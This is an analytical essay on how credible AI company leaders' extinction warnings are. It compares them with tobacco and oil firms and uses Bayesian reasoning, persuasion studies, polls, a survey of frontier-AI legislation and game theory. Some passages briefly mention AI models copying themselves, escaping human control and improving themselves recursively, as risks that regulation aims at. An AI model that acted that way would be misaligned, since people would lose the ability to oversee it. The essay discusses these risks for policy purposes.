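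Far fewer Americans smoke now than in 2009, though smoking had already been falling for decades, and Marlboro is still easily the most popular brand. Critics who suspect Anthropic of regulatory capture are describing something similar. But Philip Morris asked for rules after it had lost the scientific argument and while it faced enormous lawsuits, whereas Amodei was worried about AI before anybody was suing over it.

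BP was the first big oil company to break with the others on climate. In May 1997 its chief executive, John Browne, said at Stanford University that the time to consider policy was when a link between greenhouse gases and warming could not be ruled out, and that BP had reached that point. The next year he promised to cut the company's own emissions to 10 percent below their 1990 level by 2010. BP met the target about eight years early and said that the changes had saved it money, partly because it could sell gas that it had previously leaked or burned off.

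Browne's speech made BP more attractive to graduates and to European governments that were about to write climate rules. In 2000 BP adopted a sunburst logo and the slogan "Beyond Petroleum". But its emissions target left out the carbon dioxide that customers released by burning its oil and gas, which was far more than BP released itself. BP later bought other oil companies. In 2018, while supporting a price on carbon in general, it spent about $13 million to help defeat a Washington State carbon fee that it said was badly designed. In 2020 it promised to cut its oil and gas production by 40 percent within ten years, but by 2025 it had abandoned that goal and planned to produce more.

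Browne may well have been sincere. The parallel with Anthropic is uncomfortable because BP also said it would lead by example, did some things its rivals had not, and gained a better reputation for it. BP agreed to fix only the part of the problem that didn't require selling less oil.

ExxonMobil endorsed a carbon tax in January 2009, when Congress was about to consider a cap on emissions that the company liked less. In 2017 it backed a plan for a tax of $40 a ton, with the money going back to the public. The plan would also have scrapped many existing climate regulations and protected companies from lawsuits over their past emissions. ExxonMobil stood to gain a lot if Congress accepted the whole package, and it could look constructive if Congress did nothing.

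In 2021 a reporter working with Greenpeace's investigative unit posed as a recruiter and secretly filmed Keith McCoy, one of ExxonMobil's senior lobbyists in Washington. McCoy said a carbon tax was never going to happen, and that supporting one gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, apologised and said McCoy's comments did not represent the company's position. A group promoting a carbon tax suspended ExxonMobil's membership. The United States still has no federal carbon tax.

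Anthropic's June proposal has the same weakness. It would suspend frontier development worldwide only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead, and The Star says this condition is widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon. A company that doesn't want to stop can safely support a pause on those terms. But nobody has recorded an Anthropic lobbyist admitting to this. ExxonMobil also never had to pay the tax it said it wanted, whereas Anthropic has supported specific bills that had a real chance of passing, including one that became law.

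## How much should such a warning count, and do people believe it?

A company that gains from sounding alarmed may warn people even if its product is safe. If Anthropic's warnings help it hire engineers or look responsible, they are weaker evidence of danger than the same warnings from a company that could only be hurt by giving them. They are still evidence, though, and simple probability theory helps show how much they should count.

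### The arithmetic of a warning

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, describes how far new evidence should change a belief. Someone starts with a prior, which is the probability they gave a claim before the evidence arrived. They then estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and then:

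odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI threatens human survival, and an AI company then issues an extinction warning. The person thinks such a company would issue this warning in 60 percent of cases where the danger is real and in 40 percent of cases where it isn't. Out of 1,000 cases, the danger would be real in 100, and the company would warn in 60 of those. It would also warn in 360 of the other 900. Of the 420 warnings, 60 would be correct, so the person should raise their estimate of the danger from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

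Now suppose the company would warn in only 10 percent of the cases where there is no danger. There would be 90 false alarms instead of 360, and 60 of the 150 warnings would be correct, so the person should put the chance of danger at 40 percent. The company still reports real dangers at the same rate as before, and its warning counts for more only because it gives fewer false alarms.

Most of the argument over the companies' motives is about how often they would warn if there were no real danger. If Serazio is right that a warning doubles as a sales pitch, that rate is fairly high. But the heads of most very large technology companies play the danger down, which suggests a lower one. Nobody can measure the rate, because that would require counting warnings across many AI industries known to be safe. Forty percent seems quite plausible for a young company that wants to hire people who fear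 AI, but far too high for Microsoft.

### Denials and leaks

The same method works for an oil company's denial and for a leaked internal memo. The table uses a prior of 10 percent in every row for easy comparison, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Evidence | How likely if the danger is real | How likely if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning from a company that may gain by it | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
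| Warning from a company that would probably lose by it | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |
| Denial from a company that would lose by admitting the danger | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | 9.6% |
| Private finding by the company's own scientists | 70% | 7% | 10 | 53% |

An oil company in the 1990s had an obvious reason to say the science was unsettled, whether or not it was, so Mobil's advertorials should barely have changed a careful reader's mind. Jensen Huang's prediction that AI has no chance of ending the world by 2030 has a similar problem, since his company, Nvidia, sells the chips. That doesn't make him wrong, but his prediction shouldn't reassure anyone much unless he has good reasons for it.

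An admission from the same oil company would have been very informative. If the company denies a real danger 95 percent of the time and an unreal one 99 percent of the time, it admits a real danger 5 percent of the time and an unreal one 1 percent of the time. An admission would therefore raise belief that the danger is real from 10 percent to about 36 percent. So John Browne's 1997 speech accepting the case for climate policy was stronger evidence than years of denials by BP's competitors, even though BP's reputation benefited.

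Leaked findings count for a lot because the writer usually wasn't trying to persuade the public. Exxon's planners were writing for managers who had to decide where to invest and needed forecasts that were roughly right. But a researcher may still exaggerate a problem to protect a budget, or understate one to please the boss.

The value of a leak also depends on what the reader already knows. When journalists published Exxon's memos in 2015, the memos were very good evidence about the company but added almost nothing to what people already knew about the climate.

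### Sincerity and accuracy

A warning can be sincere and still mistaken. Suppose we knew that everyone at an AI company meant what they said. People who already fear AI are more likely to join a company that promises to make it safe, so the staff might believe in the danger in 80 percent of cases where it is real and in 50 percent of cases where it isn't. Their warning would then raise our estimate that the danger is real from 10 percent to only about 15 percent. More proof of their sincerity couldn't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about their judgement.

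This is why Karpf can accept that AI leaders believe what they say without sharing their fear. It also limits what we can learn from Amodei's early warnings, because he was worried before the models existed and might well have stayed worried however they turned out.

Amodei's later change of mind about a pause is better evidence in this respect, because he gave reasons that outsiders could at least partly check, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Someone who disagrees with him about extinction can still learn from the incident.

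### Words and costly acts

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Signing the 2023 extinction statement was close to this, since the signatories promised nothing. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in a 1982 paper that cheap talk can still inform a listener if the speaker and listener want similar things, but that it becomes less informative as their interests diverge.

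A costly signal, by contrast, is credible only if an insincere person wouldn't find it worthwhile, however expensive it is. The standard example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. A degree could show an employer that someone is able even if the person learned nothing useful at university, as long as less able people would find the degree too hard to be worth getting.

Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement passes this test well, because he expected it to cost him most of his family's wealth. Someone who didn't care about being free to criticise the company would probably have signed. Anthropic's six-week training delay is less clear, because its shares rose on the day and a company that cared only about its image might have thought the delay worthwhile.

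People sometimes disagree about whether a statement could hurt the speaker's side. When Evan Hubinger backed Jacob Coxon's resignation post, Anthropic was weeks from selling shares. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing". A blunder would make it a statement against interest, meaning one that would harm the speaker's own side if people believed it, while marketing would carry no such risk. The wording is the same either way, so readers have to judge from other evidence, such as Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, which a marketing department would probably not want investors to read.

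A resignation can show that an engineer is really frightened, but only the engineer's evidence can show whether the fear is justified. People have given up careers and fortunes for beliefs that turned out to be false.

### Ten executives are not ten witnesses

Suppose ten AI executives each issue a weak warning, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the warnings were independent, we could multiply their ratios to get about 58, which would raise a 10 percent belief to about 87 percent.

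But the executives aren't independent. They run similar companies, need money from similar investors and recruit from the same small group of engineers. If a shared incentive would lead all ten to warn together whether or not the danger was real, then nine of the warnings add nothing, and belief should stay at 14 percent. A more realistic guess might be that the ten warnings count as about two independent ones, which would give 20 percent.

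Many of them have also read the same books and arguments about superintelligence, and several have worked together. If an influential early argument was wrong, they could all be wrong in the same way, even without a financial motive.

The same applies to the employees who backed Coxon. Two had already supported the account when *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called it "broadly accurate". Their support is good evidence of what people at Anthropic think, because they hear it every day, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, which none of them has observed. They also probably formed their views by talking to each other.

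Agreement from people who don't share the executives' financial incentives, such as Yoshua Bengio or the academics in the survey that Alexander cites, should count for more. They may have read some of the same arguments, so they aren't fully independent either.

How much this matters depends on how the probability will be used. Axios points out that a 10 percent estimate inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept a 10 percent risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Someone who already finds a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable doesn't need to settle whether the right figure is 14 percent or 40. The size of the update matters most to people who started near zero, though even a warning with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises a prior of 0.1 percent only to about 0.6 percent.

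### How audiences judge a speaker's motives

Few people do these sums, but experiments suggest that people do something similar by instinct. In a 1966 study, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave some participants an interview in which a convicted criminal argued for either stricter or more lenient courts. Others read the same arguments attributed to a respected public official. The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for leniency, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stricter courts. The experiment has become a textbook example of how people trust speakers who have nothing to gain, and appears as one in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*.

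In a 1978 experiment, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked more closely at why this happens. Participants read about a small town in the American West where the main employer was polluting a river (Wood, 1978, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*). The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or slowly and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers wrote the description so that readers would start out neutral. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of the quick change.

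The researchers varied what participants knew about the lawyer and his audience. Some learned that he had worked with environmental interests, others that he had worked with industry. In some versions he spoke to the company's workers, who would not want to hear his message. In others he spoke to environmentalists and to business people who depended on tourism.

Participants were less persuaded when the lawyer said what they expected. If he had an environmental background, they thought he was sincere but saw the facts in a biased way, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. If he was speaking to environmentalists, they thought he was insincere and telling the audience what it wanted to hear, which was termed a reporting bias. When he went against his background or his audience, they were more likely to conclude that the facts had led him to his position.

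Critics accuse the leaders of AI companies of both biases. Marx and Seymour describe the warnings as a way to impress investors, which would be a reporting bias. Karpf and Ball say the leaders have come to believe their own story, which would be a knowledge bias. If people respond to AI warnings as they did to the lawyer, either suspicion would make the warnings less persuasive, and proving that the leaders are sincere would remove only the suspicion of reporting bias.

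A warning from an AI company may also lose some of its effect as people get used to it. The criminal was persuasive because nobody expected him to ask for stricter courts. In 2014 few people would have expected the founder of an AI company to call AI dangerous. By late 2026 the public had heard such warnings for years, along with the theory that they were marketing, so a new one from Amodei was no longer surprising. An oil company that admitted the danger of warming in 1990 would have gained much more from surprise.

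The experiments have limits as evidence about AI. Wood lists about ten studies with similar results, but notes that researchers didn't always find the effect. In a study by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who said what the audience expected seemed slightly less credible than one the audience knew nothing about, but was just as persuasive. Participants in such studies were often students reading about something that didn't affect them much. Wood also predicted that the effect would fail for extreme claims, because an audience that finds a position unacceptable won't believe the facts could have led anyone to it. She tested this with students' views on restricting pornography. A warning of human extinction is about as extreme as a claim can be, so if her prediction holds in general, many people will reject it whoever gives it.

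Distrust may also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people discounted material from untrustworthy sources when they first read it. Some weeks later, they tended to remember the content without connecting it to the source, and accepted more of it. Later researchers have found this "sleeper effect" hard to reproduce except under particular conditions. The effect could have helped Mobil, whose readers might have remembered the claim that climate science was uncertain but forgotten who paid for the page. It could also help an AI leader whose warning people first dismissed as hype.

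People who feel personally involved in an issue seem to give less weight to who is speaking. In an experiment reported in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), participants read either two or six arguments from someone likable or unlikable. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their minds more when they read six arguments, and it made no difference whether they liked the speaker. The others relied more on whether they liked the speaker. So people who think AI will affect their own lives may want to judge the arguments for themselves, but AI companies keep so much of the evidence private that even these people have to decide whom to trust.

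### What happens when people hear about extinction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the complaint that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

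The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. Hoes has called the extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom", and *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that any bias she had would more likely have pushed the result the other way.

This is good evidence against the idea that fearing one thing leaves a person with less fear for another. It doesn't settle what happens in a parliament or a newspaper, where time and space are limited. A legislator could care about both kinds of harm and still spend the only available week of hearings on one of them. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

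Hoes and Gilardi varied the message rather than the speaker. To find out what a warning from an AI company adds, a researcher would need to show the same words to similar groups, telling one group that they came from an AI executive, another that they came from an academic, and a third that they came from a campaigner. The experiments of 1966 and 1978 suggest that the executive might be surprisingly persuasive to people who think the warning is bad for business, but unpersuasive to those who think it helps.

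Longer contact with the arguments can change people's minds a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event that included a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe if people developed advanced AI unimpeded rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards. People who already knew a lot about the subject changed their estimates less, as one would expect if the others were learning something new. But people who go to a talk about AI risk are not typical, and their initial estimate of 50 percent was already very high. A survey taken before and after one event also can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the speakers.

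People may agree with a warning but not act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to picture what extinction would mean for their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more effectively. The researchers were writing ten months before Coxon resigned, and campaigners want to know which messages work, but their conclusion fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people care more about the immediate harms.

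### A hundred million views

Three researchers have resigned from frontier AI companies with widely read warnings on X. Lichtenberg compares how many views they had.

| Researcher | Company and date | Warning | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
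| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | The companies were "gambling with our lives" | More than 100 million within days |

Coxon's audience was clearly far larger than Leike's, with over 110 million views according to Axios, though the figures cover different time spans and aren't strictly comparable. Yet Leike was the more senior witness, as a former leader of OpenAI's superintelligence team. If attention had depended on the quality of the evidence, Leike's post would probably have drawn more.

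Lichtenberg explains the difference mainly by timing. In early 2026 American opinion had turned against data centres, and by September, 77 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. So many readers were already angry with AI companies when Coxon's post appeared. Hubinger's estimate also gave journalists a number to put in a headline.

Chance could also have played a large part. Lichtenberg cites research on information cascades, in which people see that many others have accepted a claim and reasonably follow them instead of relying on their own judgement. Each new supporter makes the claim look stronger to the next person, although few have added any evidence. The ten executives posed the same problem on a much smaller scale. A cascade can begin because a popular account happens to share a post at the right moment. It can spread a true warning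 as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence either way about AI.

View counts are also a poor measure of belief. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and one person can add several. Lichtenberg's article gives the figure first as 100 million views and then, wrongly, as 100 million "accounts", which would be a much larger audience. Many who saw the post may have scrolled past it, and some shared it to mock it.

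### What Americans tell pollsters

Polling shows no clear sign that Coxon's post changed many people's views of AI. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans said in a Quinnipiac University poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, after the post and Amodei's call for pacing, the figure was 53 percent, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That change is too small to be meaningful, and because the question was about daily life, the post could still have made people more afraid of extinction without affecting their answers.

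Pollsters have also asked about extinction, but in different ways. In October 2025, 53 percent of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In mid-September 2026, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that result from a poll for Politico. Two weeks later, 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival".

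The rise across these three figures may be entirely due to differences in the questions' wording rather than growing fear. Someone who thinks there is a 2 percent chance of extinction could honestly tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned and tell YouGov that extinction is unlikely.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, tries to avoid the problem of wording by comparing five surveys. He used only surveys that recruited people at random, because polls that anyone can join may give absurd results. One such poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, while the Pew Research Center found 3 percent in a random sample. All five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In Pew's survey from June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than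 concerned. In 2021, only about twice as many people were concerned as were excited.

Pew did its survey before the Hugging Face incident, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation, which means much of the public's unease came before the most dramatic warnings. The unease also seems to have several causes. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried about models acting on their own to harm people, but it also found optimism about scientific advances and fear for jobs.

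Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, takes the Politico poll as a sign that the public believes AI leaders' warnings. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* similarly describes the founders as baffled that people took them at their word. The leaders surely had some influence, since they helped make extinction a respectable subject. But the polls don't show where people got their fear, and many could have got it from films, the news or their own experience of AI.

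Most Americans don't trust the people giving the warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45 percent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent had not so much, and only 3 percent had a lot. A large share of the public must therefore both fear AI and distrust the executives who say it is dangerous. People may fear AI partly because they don't trust those who control it, and the 1966 experiment with the criminal showed that an audience can believe a disreputable speaker who seems to be arguing against his own interests.

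Oil executives have had the same problem. When Pew asked Americans in 2016 whom they trusted for full and accurate information about the causes of climate change, only 7 percent trusted energy industry leaders a lot, compared with 39 percent for climate scientists. Pew's question was narrower than Quinnipiac's and was asked ten years earlier, so we can't tell from the two polls which industry people trust less. They do suggest that warning of a danger hasn't made AI leaders much more trusted than oil executives were after denying one.

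People who use chatbots may still sincerely fear that AI will cause extinction. SmarterArticles describes people reading about extinction and then asking a chatbot to draft an email. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. One person who stopped using them would lose that help without noticeably changing the chance of extinction, just as one driver who gives up a car has no noticeable effect on the climate.

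Support for regulation is a better guide to what people want, because a law would apply to everyone. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. In the same poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. A week later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64 percent held that view in an AP-NORC poll. These majorities are closer to Amodei's position than to Huang's. But people can support a safety standard in a phone poll without paying for it or ranking it against their other concerns, and a politician would want to know whether it would affect their vote.

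## Have the warnings led to restraint or law?

Governments have taken many steps on frontier AI since the extinction statement of May 2023, some of them legally binding. But no American legislature has yet given an agency the power to stop a company from training a model the agency thinks is dangerous.

| Date | Measure | What companies must do, or promised to do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments by seven companies | Test models before release and share what they learn about risks | No |
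| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order | Tell the government about very large training runs and safety test results | Yes, until January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit in Britain | Let governments test new models | No |
| 2024 | EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most powerful models, and report serious incidents | Yes |
| 2025–26 | State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Disclose safety procedures and report serious incidents | Yes |
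| June 2026 | President Trump's executive order | Give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before release | No |
| September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | Keep internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight | No |

### Promises in 2023

On May 24, 2023, six days before the extinction statement came out, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and discussed risks that included "existential threats". That October Sunak quoted the statement in a speech. The next week he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The warnings helped here, since Sunak used them to explain why he was acting. But he said in the same speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and the summit led to promises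 and more government testing, but no power to block a model.

The companies' warnings were probably one of several influences on the White House. Officials had already called in the heads of four AI companies in early May, before the statement. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given the president plenty more to worry about. Biden's order in October made developers report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than any known model had used. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

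### Europe and the states

The EU AI Act is the strongest of these laws. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted binding rules for large general-purpose models. That November, after lobbying by the European startups Mistral and Aleph Alpha, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the rules with self-regulation, but they mostly failed. Under the final Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as a "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must test the model, reduce severe risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

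The Act's explanatory text mentions models that copy themselves and problems of human control, so its drafters had heard such fears. Independent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio had expressed the same fears, and we can't separate their influence from the companies'. The companies' message was also inconsistent, since OpenAI's lobbying did not match its warnings and Mistral gave no warnings.

The warnings persuaded California's legislature to pass SB 1047, a bill on AI catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his veto message, in which he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their 2025 report drew on the histories of tobacco and energy companies to argue that AI developers should have to disclose more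 about their risks, and SB 53 became law later that year.

New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois passed SB 315. Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass all three. That is plausible, because a legislator accused of stifling the industry could reply that one of its leading companies supported the bill. But these bills were about disclosure. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thought companies should first have to disclose their safety procedures and incidents, and legislators could then use this evidence to write stricter laws.

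### Washington before and after the election

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, this prompted the administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry.

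In June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finalised a framework for the tests in August but had not published it by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

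Mythos also influenced Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support an AI bill that overrode state laws. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that the Mythos announcement had motivated her. The two negotiated the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill on frontier AI safety. One specific disclosure about what a model could do seems to have moved a sceptical administration and an undecided legislator further than three years of general statements about extinction. The disclosure also came from a company, but officials could check it against real software and its flaws.

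The September warnings drew a very different response. The day after Amodei called for pacing, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson went on two television programmes to oppose a moratorium and say that companies had a responsibility to make their products safe. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that David Sacks had already told Amodei to slow down if he wanted to and stop pretending he needed permission.

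The accord of September 29 followed the same reasoning. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it is one page long and that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". It refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility". Here the warnings may have hindered legislation, because politicians who didn't want a law could answer that people so worried about their own products should simply be more careful.

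Officials have also used older powers to restrain companies. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks because of export controls, which Congress did not design for this purpose. LawAI considers it a serious problem when officials apply such powers to frontier AI without due process for the company, and wants legislation to fix it.

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most drastic bill, which would ban superintelligence. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) calls it one of the most radical bills in American history. None of these bills had become law when VandeHei and Allen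 (2026) wrote *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, which found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

The November elections improved the chances of a federal law. The morning after, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. He didn't think AI had decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures, more than 30 of which restricted data centres. Trahan (2026) is less cautious, arguing in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed guardrails and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

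Trump can still veto a bill. If Hashim's figures hold and everyone votes, overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this to push Congress towards light regulation, the approach his employer, the libertarian Cato Institute, prefers.

A federal law may depend more on state laws than on the warnings. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found from earlier cases that Congress is most likely to regulate an industry when it fears a growing number of state laws more than a single federal one. Companies then accept federal rules in return for relief from state laws. Each new state law gives AI companies more reason to accept that trade, whatever their leaders say about extinction. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections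 could bring a federal standard but doesn't expect it to end the differences between state laws.

### Why a company may warn and still not stop

"Pacing the Frontier", which was signed by employees, says that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but it may be a slightly different problem that needs a different solution.

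Two hypothetical AI companies, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down or race. The made-up numbers below show how much their leaders like each result, based on both profit and fear of a disaster. A's number comes first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies like it best when both slow down. But if B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing, so A races as well. Now suppose A isn't sure what B will do, and thinks B will slow down with probability p:

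value of slowing = 4p

value of racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Slowing is the better choice for a company only if the probability p that the other will also slow is more than two-thirds. If each company is only 60 percent sure that the other will slow, both will race, even though both sincerely want to slow down and would be better off if they both did.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, and verification can solve it. If outside evaluators work inside both companies and report that both have slowed down, each company can be almost certain that the other has. Neither then has a reason to cheat, because slowing together is worth 4 to each company and racing alone is worth only 3.

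In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would most like to race alone, perhaps because it could then take most of the market. We can show this by changing each 3 in the table to a 5. Racing is then worth 3p + 2, which is always more than the 4p from slowing down, because p can't be greater than 1. So each company will race even if it is certain that the other will slow down. An evaluator could report the cheating, but the report alone wouldn't make cheating unprofitable.

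A law could make slowing down the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. Suppose a government fines any company that races, and the fine takes 3 points from that company's payoff. If the other company slows down, racing is now worth 2 points and slowing down is worth 4. If the other company races, racing is worth −1 and slowing down is worth 0. Any fine above 2 points would work if companies were certain to pay it. If inspectors caught only half of the companies that raced, the fine would have to be above 4 points, so a law also needs verification.

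Verification might work without a law if the companies could respond to each other quickly. A company that races alone gains 1 point until its rival notices. After that both race, and the first company loses 2 points in every later period compared with slowing together. But the threat of those losses would do little to deter racing if a short lead could settle the contest, as many people who worry about recursive self-improvement expect.

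So a chief executive can honestly fear AI, warn the public and keep building. We can also use the example to test this excuse. In both versions, the companies would rather slow down together than race together, so they should welcome a law that binds them both. Amodei now asks for one. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fits the excuse badly, because the bill would have covered its main American rivals, though it would have done little about most Chinese ones.

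The example also leaves out companies whose leaders aren't afraid. A leader who thinks the danger is small, as Mark Zuckerberg seems to, may prefer that every company race rather than that every company slow down. That leader's company faces no dilemma and will not join a voluntary slowdown, and then the others may not either.

### Were oil companies in the same position?

If Exxon had cut its oil production in 1982, other producers would have replaced much of the missing oil, so Exxon would have lost a lot of money with very little benefit to the climate. A carbon tax or a limit on emissions would have avoided this problem by applying to every company.

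But the industry fought the Kyoto treaty and Clinton's energy tax, either of which would have bound their competitors too. Companies that wanted to slow down but feared losing business to rivals would have had good reason to support such rules. Most of them probably preferred to keep selling. A general limit would have reduced their sales within a few years, while most of the damage from warming would fall on other people, decades later. AI leaders would die in an extinction along with their customers, so those who believe their own warnings have a much stronger personal reason to want everyone to slow down.

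Competition also doesn't explain the doubt campaign. An oil company could have kept producing oil while telling the truth about the science. BP did roughly this after 1997, and its reputation improved.

### What Amodei wants Congress to do

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that disclosure was no longer enough and proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. Outside experts would test them for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of a model that failed. He thought even stricter rules might become necessary later, when models were more like nuclear material.

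The outline that Amodei published on November 30 goes further, because it also covers models that a company trains or uses internally and never releases. He wants a federal law to have at least five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test the models.
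3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could make the wait longer.
5. The government could block the training or use of models above certain levels of capability if safety and security had not improved to match.

The fourth element deals with recursive self-improvement. Amodei points out that AI companies have used models for years for ordinary tasks like writing code that filters data, so a complete ban would be impractical. A waiting period would still let the models help, while giving people time to study each one before it helped build the next. He says he wants all this in law because that is "the only way to ensure universal compliance".

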